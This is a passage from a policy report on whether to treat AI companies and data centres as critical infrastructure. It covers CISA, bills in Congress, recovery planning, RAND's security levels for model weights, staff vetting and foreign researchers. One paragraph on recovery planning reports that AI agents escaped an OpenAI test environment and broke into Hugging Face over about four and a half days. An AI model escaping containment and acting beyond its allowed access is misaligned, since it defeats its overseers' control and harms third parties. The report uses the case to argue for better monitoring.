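The American Security Project wants CISA to lead the new sector. ARI's report calls for an "AI-specific" lead agency, and Maksimov told Johnson that CISA made the most sense, citing its legal mission, its experience with eight existing sectors and its work on security problems that cross industries. Because AI is spreading through finance, energy and government services, she wanted an agency that can coordinate with every other department.

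Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, predicted a turf war among federal agencies. The Commerce and Treasury departments have become more prominent under President Trump, and other agencies also have a stake. King & Spalding reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had talked to companies about an industry-run regulator for frontier AI. A bill before the Senate would give the National Security Agency (NSA) a formal role in testing models.

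CISA's record is another reason for doubt. Montgomery, who favours a new sector, testified that the agency's latest public plan for the communications sector dated from 2015. CISA had given congressional auditors a newer plan in September 2025 but did not appear to have published it. It had also not yet fulfilled a 2021 recommendation to assess whether its help to communications companies worked. The agency has since begun to rebuild after heavy staff losses, but in November 2026 the nominee to run it was among several facing obstacles in the Senate, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Andersen, the acting director, has played down formal designations and believes working relationships should guide which agency takes the lead, CyberScoop reported.

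CISA is still a reasonable choice to lead a data centre sector, since it already handles information technology and communications. The case for it is weaker if the sector includes models, because judging whether someone has tampered with a model requires expertise that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation may be better placed to supply. ARI proposes that the two bodies write security guidance for data centres together. Some existing sectors have two lead agencies, so a president could have both bodies lead the whole sector, although this might cause the same confusion that Ogles complained about.

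### What a president can do alone

A president could create the sector by amending NSM-22 or replacing it, as the American Security Project recommends. In the same document, the president could name the lead agency, tell intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI companies, and order officials to decide which companies are important enough to receive help first. A later president could reverse these decisions just as easily.

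Congress would have to supply most new powers and money. ARI wants it to direct CISA to audit AI data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards. ARI also wants Congress to fund the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a military research agency, to develop security technology that companies can afford. The American Security Project wants permanent legal protection for companies that share information about cyber threats. The law that provided this protection lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only until September 30, 2026.

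According to both reports, designation would also likely bring AI companies under the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. CISA's proposed rule would already cover many of them, so a separate sector would mainly make it easier to write reporting rules specifically for AI data centres.

In September 2026 Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said the Trump administration wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime" for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. A president with that view could still sign a designation, which imposes no rules by itself, but would be less likely to support the enforceable standards that ARI wants.

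### The bills in Congress

The main bills on data centre security would not change the list of critical infrastructure sectors. The American Security Project suggests one of them, the Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act, as an alternative to a presidential designation. By its own description, the bill would extend the Defense Production Act to certain AI projects. That might help a data centre obtain power equipment, but it is a poor substitute for a lead agency and a system for sharing warnings.

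Two other bills deal with physical attacks. The *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), from Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, would require a strategy for defending data centres and protecting the communities around them. Subramanyam said in a press release that some of his constituents live within 100 feet of a data centre. The two reports say little about neighbours and focus on keeping the computers running.

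Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee, both Republicans, have proposed the Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act, which would let private owners of designated high-risk sites use anti-drone systems, including jammers, nets and guns. Cotton told the Daily Caller News Foundation that AI data centres could qualify, because DHS would designate individual sites instead of relying on a fixed list of sectors. A data centre could therefore gain these powers even if AI were not a sector of its own. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would give companies a sovereign power to disable or destroy aircraft. Cotton replied that owners could act only against a credible threat and that the bill contains several safeguards against abuse.

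#### Senator Warner's proposals

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, has introduced several relevant bills. The first, in June 2026, would require CISA to update its cybersecurity plans for each of the 16 existing sectors, according to Nextgov's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026). These are the outdated plans that Montgomery criticised.

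A larger package of bills followed on July 21. One of them, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would require developers to give the NSA access to their most capable models, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA could offer guidance but could not block a release. A company that refused access could face fines of at least $100,000 a day. According to Warner's office, the bill would also strengthen protections against foreign attempts to steal American AI technology and create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. It addresses the threats that concern ARI more directly than the data centre bills do, but the NSA's access to the weights would also need protection.

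The package's data centre bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, is mainly about taxes, electricity and water. It would require facilities that draw at least 25 megawatts to report their energy and water use, backup power and stored fuel, and federal agencies would publish annual reports. Residents and local officials would learn more about the burden a data centre places on their area, but attackers could read the reports too, so a security plan for data centres would have to specify how much operational detail should be public.

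#### Prospects

None of these security bills had become law by early December 2026. King & Spalding judged in July that Warner's package was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, reported that the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, with Democrats taking control. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

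Bills on electricity prices have so far attracted much more support than bills on security. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill meant to make large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, but Senate Democrats then blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Subramanyam has combined his security bill with three others on siting, energy costs and measuring energy and water use. News India Times' *Virginia Congressman Suhas Subramanyam Introduces National Data Center Plan* (2026) reported that the package would also require an assessment of national security effects before construction. Security measures may have the best chance of passing the next Congress if they are attached to popular bills on household costs.

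## The case for using existing sectors and planning for recovery

AI companies could get much of the help that advocates expect from a new critical infrastructure sector without waiting for a president or Congress to create one. They already exchange warnings with their peers, and the government can work with them through existing sectors. Sceptics of a new sector accept that AI data centres matter, but they want officials to identify the systems whose loss would do the most harm, whatever their sector, and make sure the owners can restore them quickly.

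### What existing arrangements offer

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's information sharing and analysis centre, already has a special interest group for data centre operators. In written testimony, its head, Scott Algeier, said IT-ISAC's members also include cloud providers, chip makers and AI companies. Members' dues fund the organisation, which takes no government money. Members can consult more than 330 profiles of attackers' methods and a record of over 15,000 ransomware incidents. A separate centre for AI would have to rebuild much of this or persuade the same companies to pay a second set of dues.

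The government can also bring in AI companies without creating a new sector. In July 2026 DHS launched ANCHOR-CI, a system of councils that replaces the advisory council it abolished in 2025. Some of the councils are for industries that span several sectors or fit none, according to Executive Gov, and AI fits that description well. Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, told Johnson that the system also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The director could therefore add OpenAI or Anthropic to the information technology sector.

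Supporters of voluntary coordination argue that companies understand their own systems better than officials do. A developer knows which of its computing clusters its customers depend on and which could fail unnoticed, and these may change from month to month. Algeier cited a 2012 study in which the information technology sector's coordinating council compared successful government-industry projects with unsuccessful ones. The council identified twelve practices that the successful projects shared, such as consulting companies at the "blank page" stage, before anyone had drafted a solution. Because the council represents the industry, it could be expected to favor such a finding. DHS promised to adopt the practices but, according to Algeier, did not follow through.

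Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly. Algeier testified that attackers now exploit newly disclosed software flaws within hours, where they once took days or weeks, so a rule that gave companies a month to install a patch would protect very little. CISA has had to rethink its own binding instructions to federal agencies. In June, acting director Nick Andersen said that the agency used to tell them to install every patch as fast as possible and now wanted them to concentrate on the riskiest flaws, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026). CISA was able to change its approach, so this example counts against rigid rules more than against binding ones. In a column for SC Media, Travis Rosiek of Rubrik, which sells data recovery software, similarly supported designating AI but warned against bureaucratic checklists.

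IT-ISAC's *The Building Blocks of a Better CISA Partnership* (2026) raises another objection, that compliance work can take security staff away from defence without making anyone safer. It gives no figures, and the argument applies mainly to the enforceable standards that ARI wants to add, not to designation itself.

The free services that come with designation are shrinking too. CISA ended six security assessment programmes in 2026 and left operators with a self-service questionnaire, according to consultants quoted in Global Security Mag's *CISA cuts critical infrastructure security services, concerns grow over the shrinking agency*. One of them, Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, doubted that CISA's regional staff could ever have reached all of the country's 50,000 small water utilities. Frontier developers can afford their own assessments, so giving them priority for the remaining services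 could leave less for utilities that cannot.

### Ranking assets instead of sectors

Andersen has become the main official advocate of ranking particular assets. GovCIO Media reported that CISA was shifting its focus from broad sectors to what Andersen called the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most damage to public safety, the economy or national security. Possible examples included power grid connections, communications networks and health care databases. The main reason is limited resources. MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk* reported that Andersen said in September that the government cannot protect every system equally.

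Ranking facilities by the consequences of losing them would distinguish between AI facilities within the same sector. For example, one data centre might answer requests to a consumer chatbot, and its owner could send those requests elsewhere within minutes. Another of equal size might run hospital software and have no backup site. Both could belong to an AI sector, but the second would rank far higher. A substation that supplies several data centres might rank above either of them, although it belongs to the energy sector.

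The same method would pick up suppliers that most definitions of an AI sector miss. In *From Code to Concrete*, Bob Kolasky, former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, described AI operations as a combination of existing sectors, including energy, water, telecommunications and manufacturing. He also listed companies whose importance has grown with AI. They include the chip designer Nvidia, but also Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, and Fluor, an engineering and construction firm.

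CISA and the Army are trying a version of this approach with the infrastructure that military bases depend on. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience*, reported that their working group was shifting from designating whole organisations to protecting specific defence capabilities. Applied to AI, this might mean protecting the military's access to a model, and the data centre and power supply it depends on, but not the developer's other work. In May 2026 the group was still setting its recovery targets, so the approach had not yet produced results.

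On October 26 CISA adopted ranking as its general approach in a ten-page strategy, *CISA 2030*. The agency will concentrate on infrastructure whose failure would have the most serious consequences and help the White House build a National Risk Register, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. It has not identified which services will receive less money, and the document gives AI little attention, according to press coverage summarised in The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). CISA gave itself 180 days to produce an implementation plan, so AI companies may not learn how it ranks them until spring 2027, if at all.

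Ranking has its own problems. Earlier federal lists were either too long to be useful or secret. AI sites also change quickly, so officials would have to revise the list often. If the record size for a site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about elevenfold in two years. A ranking based on disruption also leaves out theft, which doesn't interrupt operations, so a developer with valuable model weights might rank too low.

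### Planning to recover

In May 2026 Andersen said the aim was to help organisations recover quickly, not to prevent every cyber incident, according to MeriTalk. Andersen's foreword to the October strategy, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), also accepted that strong defences might not keep every intruder out. The research institute RAND (2026) has gone further and proposed making resilience the central goal of AI policy, defining it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. RAND is concerned with how society as a whole copes with AI, not only with whether data centres keep running.

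A good recovery plan works whatever caused the failure. A company that can move its customers to another region within an hour can do so after a drone strike, a flood or a mistake by its own staff. It is therefore puzzling that CISA's strategy calls for giving less weight to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", since those are the ones that cover accidents, and an accident caused Amazon's costly cloud outage in October 2025.

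Rosiek advises organisations to assume that attackers have already got in, set time limits for restoring important systems and rehearse failures, because AI can act faster than people can respond. Rosiek cites AI agents that escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, taking 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. But four and a half days is long enough for people to notice and step in, so the case supports better monitoring at least as strongly as it supports faster recovery.

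Detection matters even more when someone has tampered with a model. The developer can return to a clean copy only if it knows when the tampering began, and Algeier testified that hackers based in China have stayed hidden in networks for a year or more. Theft is worse still, because even a developer with a good recovery plan can't take back copied weights.

### AI inside other infrastructure

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) apply the idea of resilience to a different problem in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace about the use of AI inside power grids, transport, water systems and other infrastructure. They compare this with utilities connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s, which exposed them to cyber threats that they still struggle to contain. They consider the stakes higher now. If a bank's model fails, a customer might get a needless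 fraud alert, but if a utility's AI control system fails, people could lose power or water.

Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI in turn depends on power, water and telecommunications. They expect AI to replace human workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. They want governments and companies to act while the industry is still building, because changes will become much more expensive once operators have built AI into their systems.

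The call for AI development to meet established resilience standards is the part of this agenda that affects AI suppliers most directly. A water utility can keep manual controls and train staff to use them, but it has little say in how a developer builds and tests a model. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky was more specific, recommending that suppliers and data centre operators adopt measures including secure software development, mandatory cybersecurity and monitoring, and stress tests to check that the failure of one component would not bring down others. Kolasky considered making critical systems secure and resilient more important than identifying them.

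These proposals support planning for recovery, but they are hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary approach. Kolasky wants mandatory cybersecurity, which would require someone to write and enforce rules. Kolasky also expects the government to designate OpenAI, Anthropic and data centre operators eventually, but told Johnson that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. A new sector might therefore not work well.

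### What the administration and the companies have said

The Trump administration had announced no decision on an AI sector by early December 2026. Andersen's view that AI depends on critical infrastructure but is not itself part of it weighs against creating one. CISA's October strategy is consistent with that view, since it discusses AI mainly as a technology to assess, deploy and secure, and as a source of new threats, according to Executive Gov's *From AI to 6G* (2026).

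No leading frontier developer appears to have said publicly whether it wants designation, and the indirect evidence is thin. IT-ISAC opposes top-down mandates, but its position does not show what each of its AI members thinks. A Google employee was listed as a speaker at a U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation event, but it was the Foundation that described AI as "swiftly becoming critical infrastructure". The Blaze reported that on December 2 eight companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed government guidance on adopting stronger encryption, but their statement did not cover their own legal status.

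### Unreported incidents and unclear leadership

The voluntary system worked badly in 2025 and early 2026. Data centres may have been part of the discussions, as Algeier told Congress, but the government hardly took part for much of that time. By April 2026, according to Algeier, the industry councils for the critical infrastructure sectors had not met their lead agencies for over a year. CISA wanted to meet IT-ISAC's data centre group to study what the facilities depend on, but a government shutdown furloughed the team responsible and the meetings never took place.

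This evidence does not favour a new sector either, because an AI sector led by CISA would have relied on the same staff. Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026) reports that Mark Montgomery told Congress the agency could not set up information-sharing agreements without its Stakeholder Engagement Division, which had been cut deeply. ANCHOR-CI may repair some of the damage. FDD (2026), Montgomery's think tank, advised CISA to publish clear membership rules and let industries nominate their own representatives, since companies share sensitive information more readily when they trust the process.

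Industry can do some of the work alone. IT-ISAC and nine similar centres published a joint warning about Iranian hackers, but they used only public information. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told CyberMaterial that industry groups without federal oversight lack government intelligence and protection from antitrust law.

A company in a voluntary scheme can also keep an incident to itself. A developer that discovered a theft of its weights might stay silent for fear of how customers and investors would react, and other developers would then not be warned that the same thieves could be in their networks. IT-ISAC wants the proposed federal incident-reporting rule narrowed because it expects the rule to bring CISA more reports than the agency can process. That concern is fair, but a narrower rule could still require frontier developers to report serious breaches. This requirement would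 not need a new sector, though the system would no longer be wholly voluntary.

Leadership is also unclear. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported on November 2 that public discussion of the White House's group on AI and cybersecurity had left out CISA, which leads the information technology sector. Experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result. Other work on AI risk within the existing sectors has been slow. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, asked DHS to help the sectors' lead agencies assess AI risks better, but as of February 2026 the department did not expect to finish until the end of March 2027. A president could name CISA as the lead agency for AI companies within the information technology sector, which would make responsibility clearer without adding a new sector. CISA would still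 need enough staff.

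## The case for guarding frontier developers like defence facilities

Some advocates think that a new sector and better recovery plans would not adequately protect the few companies that train the most capable models. They expect such models to affect the balance of power between states, which would make the models a top target for foreign intelligence agencies. They also think no private company can hold off a determined state on its own, so they want governments to help provide isolated networks, guarded buildings, vetted staff and intelligence support.

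### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. The argument rests on a forecast that AI could match human experts within three or four years and then become decisive in military competition. A rival could then catch up on years of work and vast investment by copying one file. Aschenbrenner's worst case was a theft just as a model became able to automate AI research, because the thief could use copies of it to develop its successors.

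Aschenbrenner thought it even more urgent to protect "algorithmic secrets", the methods for building better models. These could be worth a tenfold increase in computing power or more to China. According to the essay, thousands of employees had access to them and companies did almost no background checks. An unnamed security expert thought that if China made stealing a human-level model its top priority, it would probably succeed even after the company ran a crash security programme. Cutting the risk below 10% would take something close to a government project.

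That estimate is one person's judgement, and some of the essay's forecasts now look wrong. Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but the best open-weight models now trail closed ones by only about half a year at hacking. Leaks, distillation and independent research could each help explain the small gap.

### The five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sets out how to protect model weights from theft. The team interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies, and defined five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

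| Level | Attackers | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Multifactor authentication, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, software that lets them use the weights without copying them, an insider threat programme |
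| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, processors that shield the weights during use, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very strict limits on suppliers, personal protection for executives and key staff |

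SL2 does not address insiders, although RAND considered them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. From SL3 up, the company assumes that an attacker already has some access and builds independent layers of defence, so that one failure does not expose the weights. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The limit on outgoing data shows why some SL4 protections have to be in hardware. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a text answer is tiny. If the weights are 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out only 1 megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days, even for an attacker who controls all the software, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, but others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

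The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 protections would stop any attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether companies needed to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. The levels are therefore a rough guide, and a company that adopts every measure on the SL5 list could still have its weights stolen.

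The 2024 scale also covers only the theft of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended it to the know-how that worried Aschenbrenner and identified 44 ways it could leak. An employee can give away a valuable method in a short conversation, which no limit on data transfer would prevent. Protecting know-how therefore depends much more on restricting what employees know and whom they talk to, which makes vetting more important and more intrusive.

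### From proposal to draft standard

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a national programme based on the scale. Nevo argued that companies would not buy enough security on their own because they bear only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state hid a flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer. A company that spent heavily on security would also fall behind competitors that did not.

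The essay recommends developing the tools for SL5 now without requiring companies to use them yet. The government would first study whether a highly secure AI data centre is feasible, then build small pilot sites for running models, and finally build full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. It would own these sites and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter using a real attacker's methods.

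The SL5 Task Force, an industry group founded in March 2025, published the first draft of a security standard a year later. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but they and their companies do not necessarily endorse all of it.

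Under the draft, a company would develop and train its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Systems that handle the weights would sit in even more isolated "weight enclaves", where only tested and digitally signed code could run. Researchers would do most experiments outside the enclaves, where the rules are looser. The buildings would meet the US government's standards for rooms holding highly classified information, including shielding against electronic eavesdropping.

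Companies are far from meeting the draft's requirements. Current commercial AI chips fall short, and chip makers would need years to design the missing features. The draft also requires each weight enclave to fit inside one facility and any large transfer between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media. These rules could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, so a company might have to concentrate its most important work in one place. That would reduce the risk of theft but make sabotage more damaging.

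An isolated network also does not suit a model with millions of users, because the sites that serve it must be connected to the outside world. RAND said companies would need further research before they could serve customers at SL5. The draft is mainly for a company whose internal models are close to automating AI research and whose most valuable asset is its unreleased model. For models already on sale, SL3 or SL4 is probably a more realistic goal.

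The timetable is uncertain too. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimated that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need government help. The paper was published in July 2026, so by its estimate companies would reach SL5 in mid-2031 at the earliest. Some of the researchers disclosed that they work for firms that sell AI security services and could profit from the paper's recommendations.

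### What companies say about their security

No leading developer appears to have said publicly in 2026 which RAND security level it meets. Gekker and colleagues' estimate suggests that the companies had not all reached SL3 by July. In a talk called *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said this information was not public and could offer only a personal estimate. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 of its own five-level scale in 2024, meaning it had only basic measures. In 2025 Nevo criticised DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no specific measures for comparable models.

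In November 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said in general terms that the company invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The newspaper's unnamed sources said staff had complained about lax security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. The sources also said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

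These accounts are hard to reconcile with earlier reports of a crackdown. *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* (Wilkins, July 2025) described fingerprint checks, offline systems and tighter limits on who could learn about new algorithms. OpenAI may have applied the strictest rules only to selected projects, or the former employees may have been describing earlier conditions. Without an outside audit, nobody can tell from these reports whether the company would meet SL3.

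Companies are also hiring people who know how spies work. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had been advertising more counterintelligence jobs, most with salaries between $200,000 and about $500,000. OpenAI has a former NSA director on its board, and Anthropic has added a former CIA deputy director and a former NSA cybersecurity director to an advisory council. Such people can help a company recognise a foreign operation, but they no longer have a government's legal powers.

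### The government's tools

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes closest to an official commitment to SL5. It called for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025) says the National Institute of Standards and Technology would work with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies on technical standards for them. Breaking Defense reported that the Defense Department would lead. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes the plan's requirement that the facilities resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to the definition of SL5.

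These standards would apply to data centres for government use, but companies train their frontier models at commercial sites. To cover those sites, the government would have to write the standards into contracts, attach them to funding or pass a law. A separate executive order on data centres dealt mainly with permits and resources, according to the Security Industry Association's *What the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan Means for the Security Industry* (2025).

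The government could extend stronger protection to private developers by letting them build on federal land. Gekker and colleagues suggest starting with the Energy Department, which already guards nuclear materials and secret weapons data at its sites. A developer could use a secure computing facility there without creating its own guard force and security rules. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that earlier partnerships are an imperfect precedent. In those, the government was usually the main developer of the technology and could build in security from the start, whereas AI companies already have their own buildings, staff and customers.

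In June 2026 Trump offered developers more direct help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The help could include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, security research, better protection for data centres and assistance with vetting staff. The memorandum also called for a plan to give national security agencies their own secure AI computing facilities.

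All of this is voluntary for the companies. The executive order on frontier models that Trump signed the same month also set up a voluntary framework, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The companies with the weakest security could therefore decline to take part.

The defence-grade approach includes protecting staff, unlike the proposals for a new AI sector. Nevo wanted employees to have a clear way to tell the government about threats and suspicious approaches, and suggested that people who could undermine an important system on their own might eventually need special protection.

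### Vetting staff

No general federal rule requires a frontier developer to run background checks on its researchers. One proposal for the 2026 defence authorisation act addressed insider threats only at AI companies with Defense Department contracts. Most technology companies use commercial checks, which typically confirm employment history and look for a criminal record. Gekker and colleagues point out that these checks cannot show whether someone has contacts with a foreign intelligence service or debts that make blackmail easier.

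A government clearance goes much further. Investigators look at finances, foreign travel and contacts, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Applicants give fingerprints, may have to take a polygraph test, and can face legal penalties for lying. The government could extend clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs. It could also use parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance.

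The SL5 draft adapts this system for private companies. It divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. All employees would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the government's, and those at the top two levels would also face interviews. The company would rescreen people every 13 to 18 months, most often for the most sensitive jobs. Only people at the top level could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. The draft accepts that private vetting might not be enough and that companies may need government help.

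Some companies began stricter vetting before any of these proposals. In June 2024 Google and OpenAI were screening staff more closely over fears of Chinese spying, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which cited the Financial Times. Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying* describes Strider Technologies, a private service that uses AI to flag people for further checks.

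Spies are rare, so even an accurate screening tool will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and its tool catches 80% of spies but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag four spies and about 250 innocent employees, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be spies. A flag should therefore lead to further investigation, not directly to dismissal. The tool would also miss one spy, which fits the warning in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that even world-class staff security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch.

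State law can also make vetting harder. Many frontier developers are based in California, where an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate about the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since they would have to reveal counterintelligence findings to the person under suspicion. The article suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state rules for a few sensitive jobs. Either change would make it harder for an innocent candidate to find and correct a mistake.

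### Foreign nationals

The most contentious question is whether companies should treat foreign employees differently. In late 2026 Amy Kremer, chair of Humans First, which campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, said that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information and threaten national security, according to Mint. Her warning came amid several spying cases. In one, prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia of hiding a recorder in a conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

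The government had already shown how disruptive a ban could be. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even inside the US, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, according to Just Security, and its own foreign employees lost access. The department lifted the controls on June 30, but it could impose similar ones on future models.

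American companies could lose many of their best researchers under permanent restrictions. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, a figure that includes Americans who studied abroad. Companies don't publish their own figures, so the share at any one developer could be quite different. Another study found that 38% of authors at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Restrictions would also hurt future recruitment. *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026) reports that international students earn more than half of AI-related master's degrees in the US.

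Just Security warns that researchers whom American companies reject might move to competitors, especially in China, which actively recruits them. A broad ban could hand rivals the expertise it was meant to protect. Discrimination is also a risk. When companies tightened their screening in 2024, the Financial Times reported fears of growing xenophobia in an industry with many skilled workers of Asian ancestry.

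Supporters of risk-based vetting reply that companies can judge people by their access and conduct. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. Defence and chip companies have worked under this rule for decades, using written plans that set out who may see what. At an AI company, according to Just Security, such a plan would also have to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information on demand. Most staff would need only basic checks, while anyone able to move raw weights would face the most rigorous ones.

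This approach is much fairer than a ban, but it does not remove the problem. Under the arms export rules that the article recommends as a guide, warning signs include regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals. An employee who often visits parents in China could show both signs. Chinese nationals would also remain at a disadvantage because the exceptions that let companies share some technology with citizens of partner countries do not cover them. Companies would need to consider cases individually and give employees a way to appeal.

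### Slower work

Strict security also slows research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that protection against states would greatly slow both safety research and work on making AI more capable. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules for staff could drive away talented people.

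Aschenbrenner replied that the slowdown is a collective problem. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown alone loses ground to its American competitors, but if they all accept it, the United States keeps most of its lead instead of having everything stolen. He also expected gradual changes to be less disruptive than a sudden government crackdown later.

The first reply assumes that the choice is between a small delay and total loss. A 10% slowdown would set American companies back about 1.2 months a year. If a successful theft would erase a six-month lead, security would have to cut the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points to be worth the delay. With a 30% slowdown, it would have to cut that chance by at least 60 points. This calculation leaves out other benefits, such as keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists, but it shows that the case depends heavily on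 how likely theft is and how much the measures slow research, and nobody has published good estimates of either.

Nevo proposes preparing SL5 protections but switching them on only when needed. This would postpone much of the cost, although companies would still have to start early on the buildings and chips. Someone would also have to recognise at least six months ahead when the protections would be needed, and a spy might get in before then. Some deterrence theorists also worry that a rival who saw the preparations might attack before they were complete.

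## The case for leaving AI projects open to sabotage

Some deterrence theorists think SL5 protection would make war between AI powers more likely. The best-known version of this view appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Under their theory, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects, which works only if the projects stay vulnerable.

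### How the threat would work

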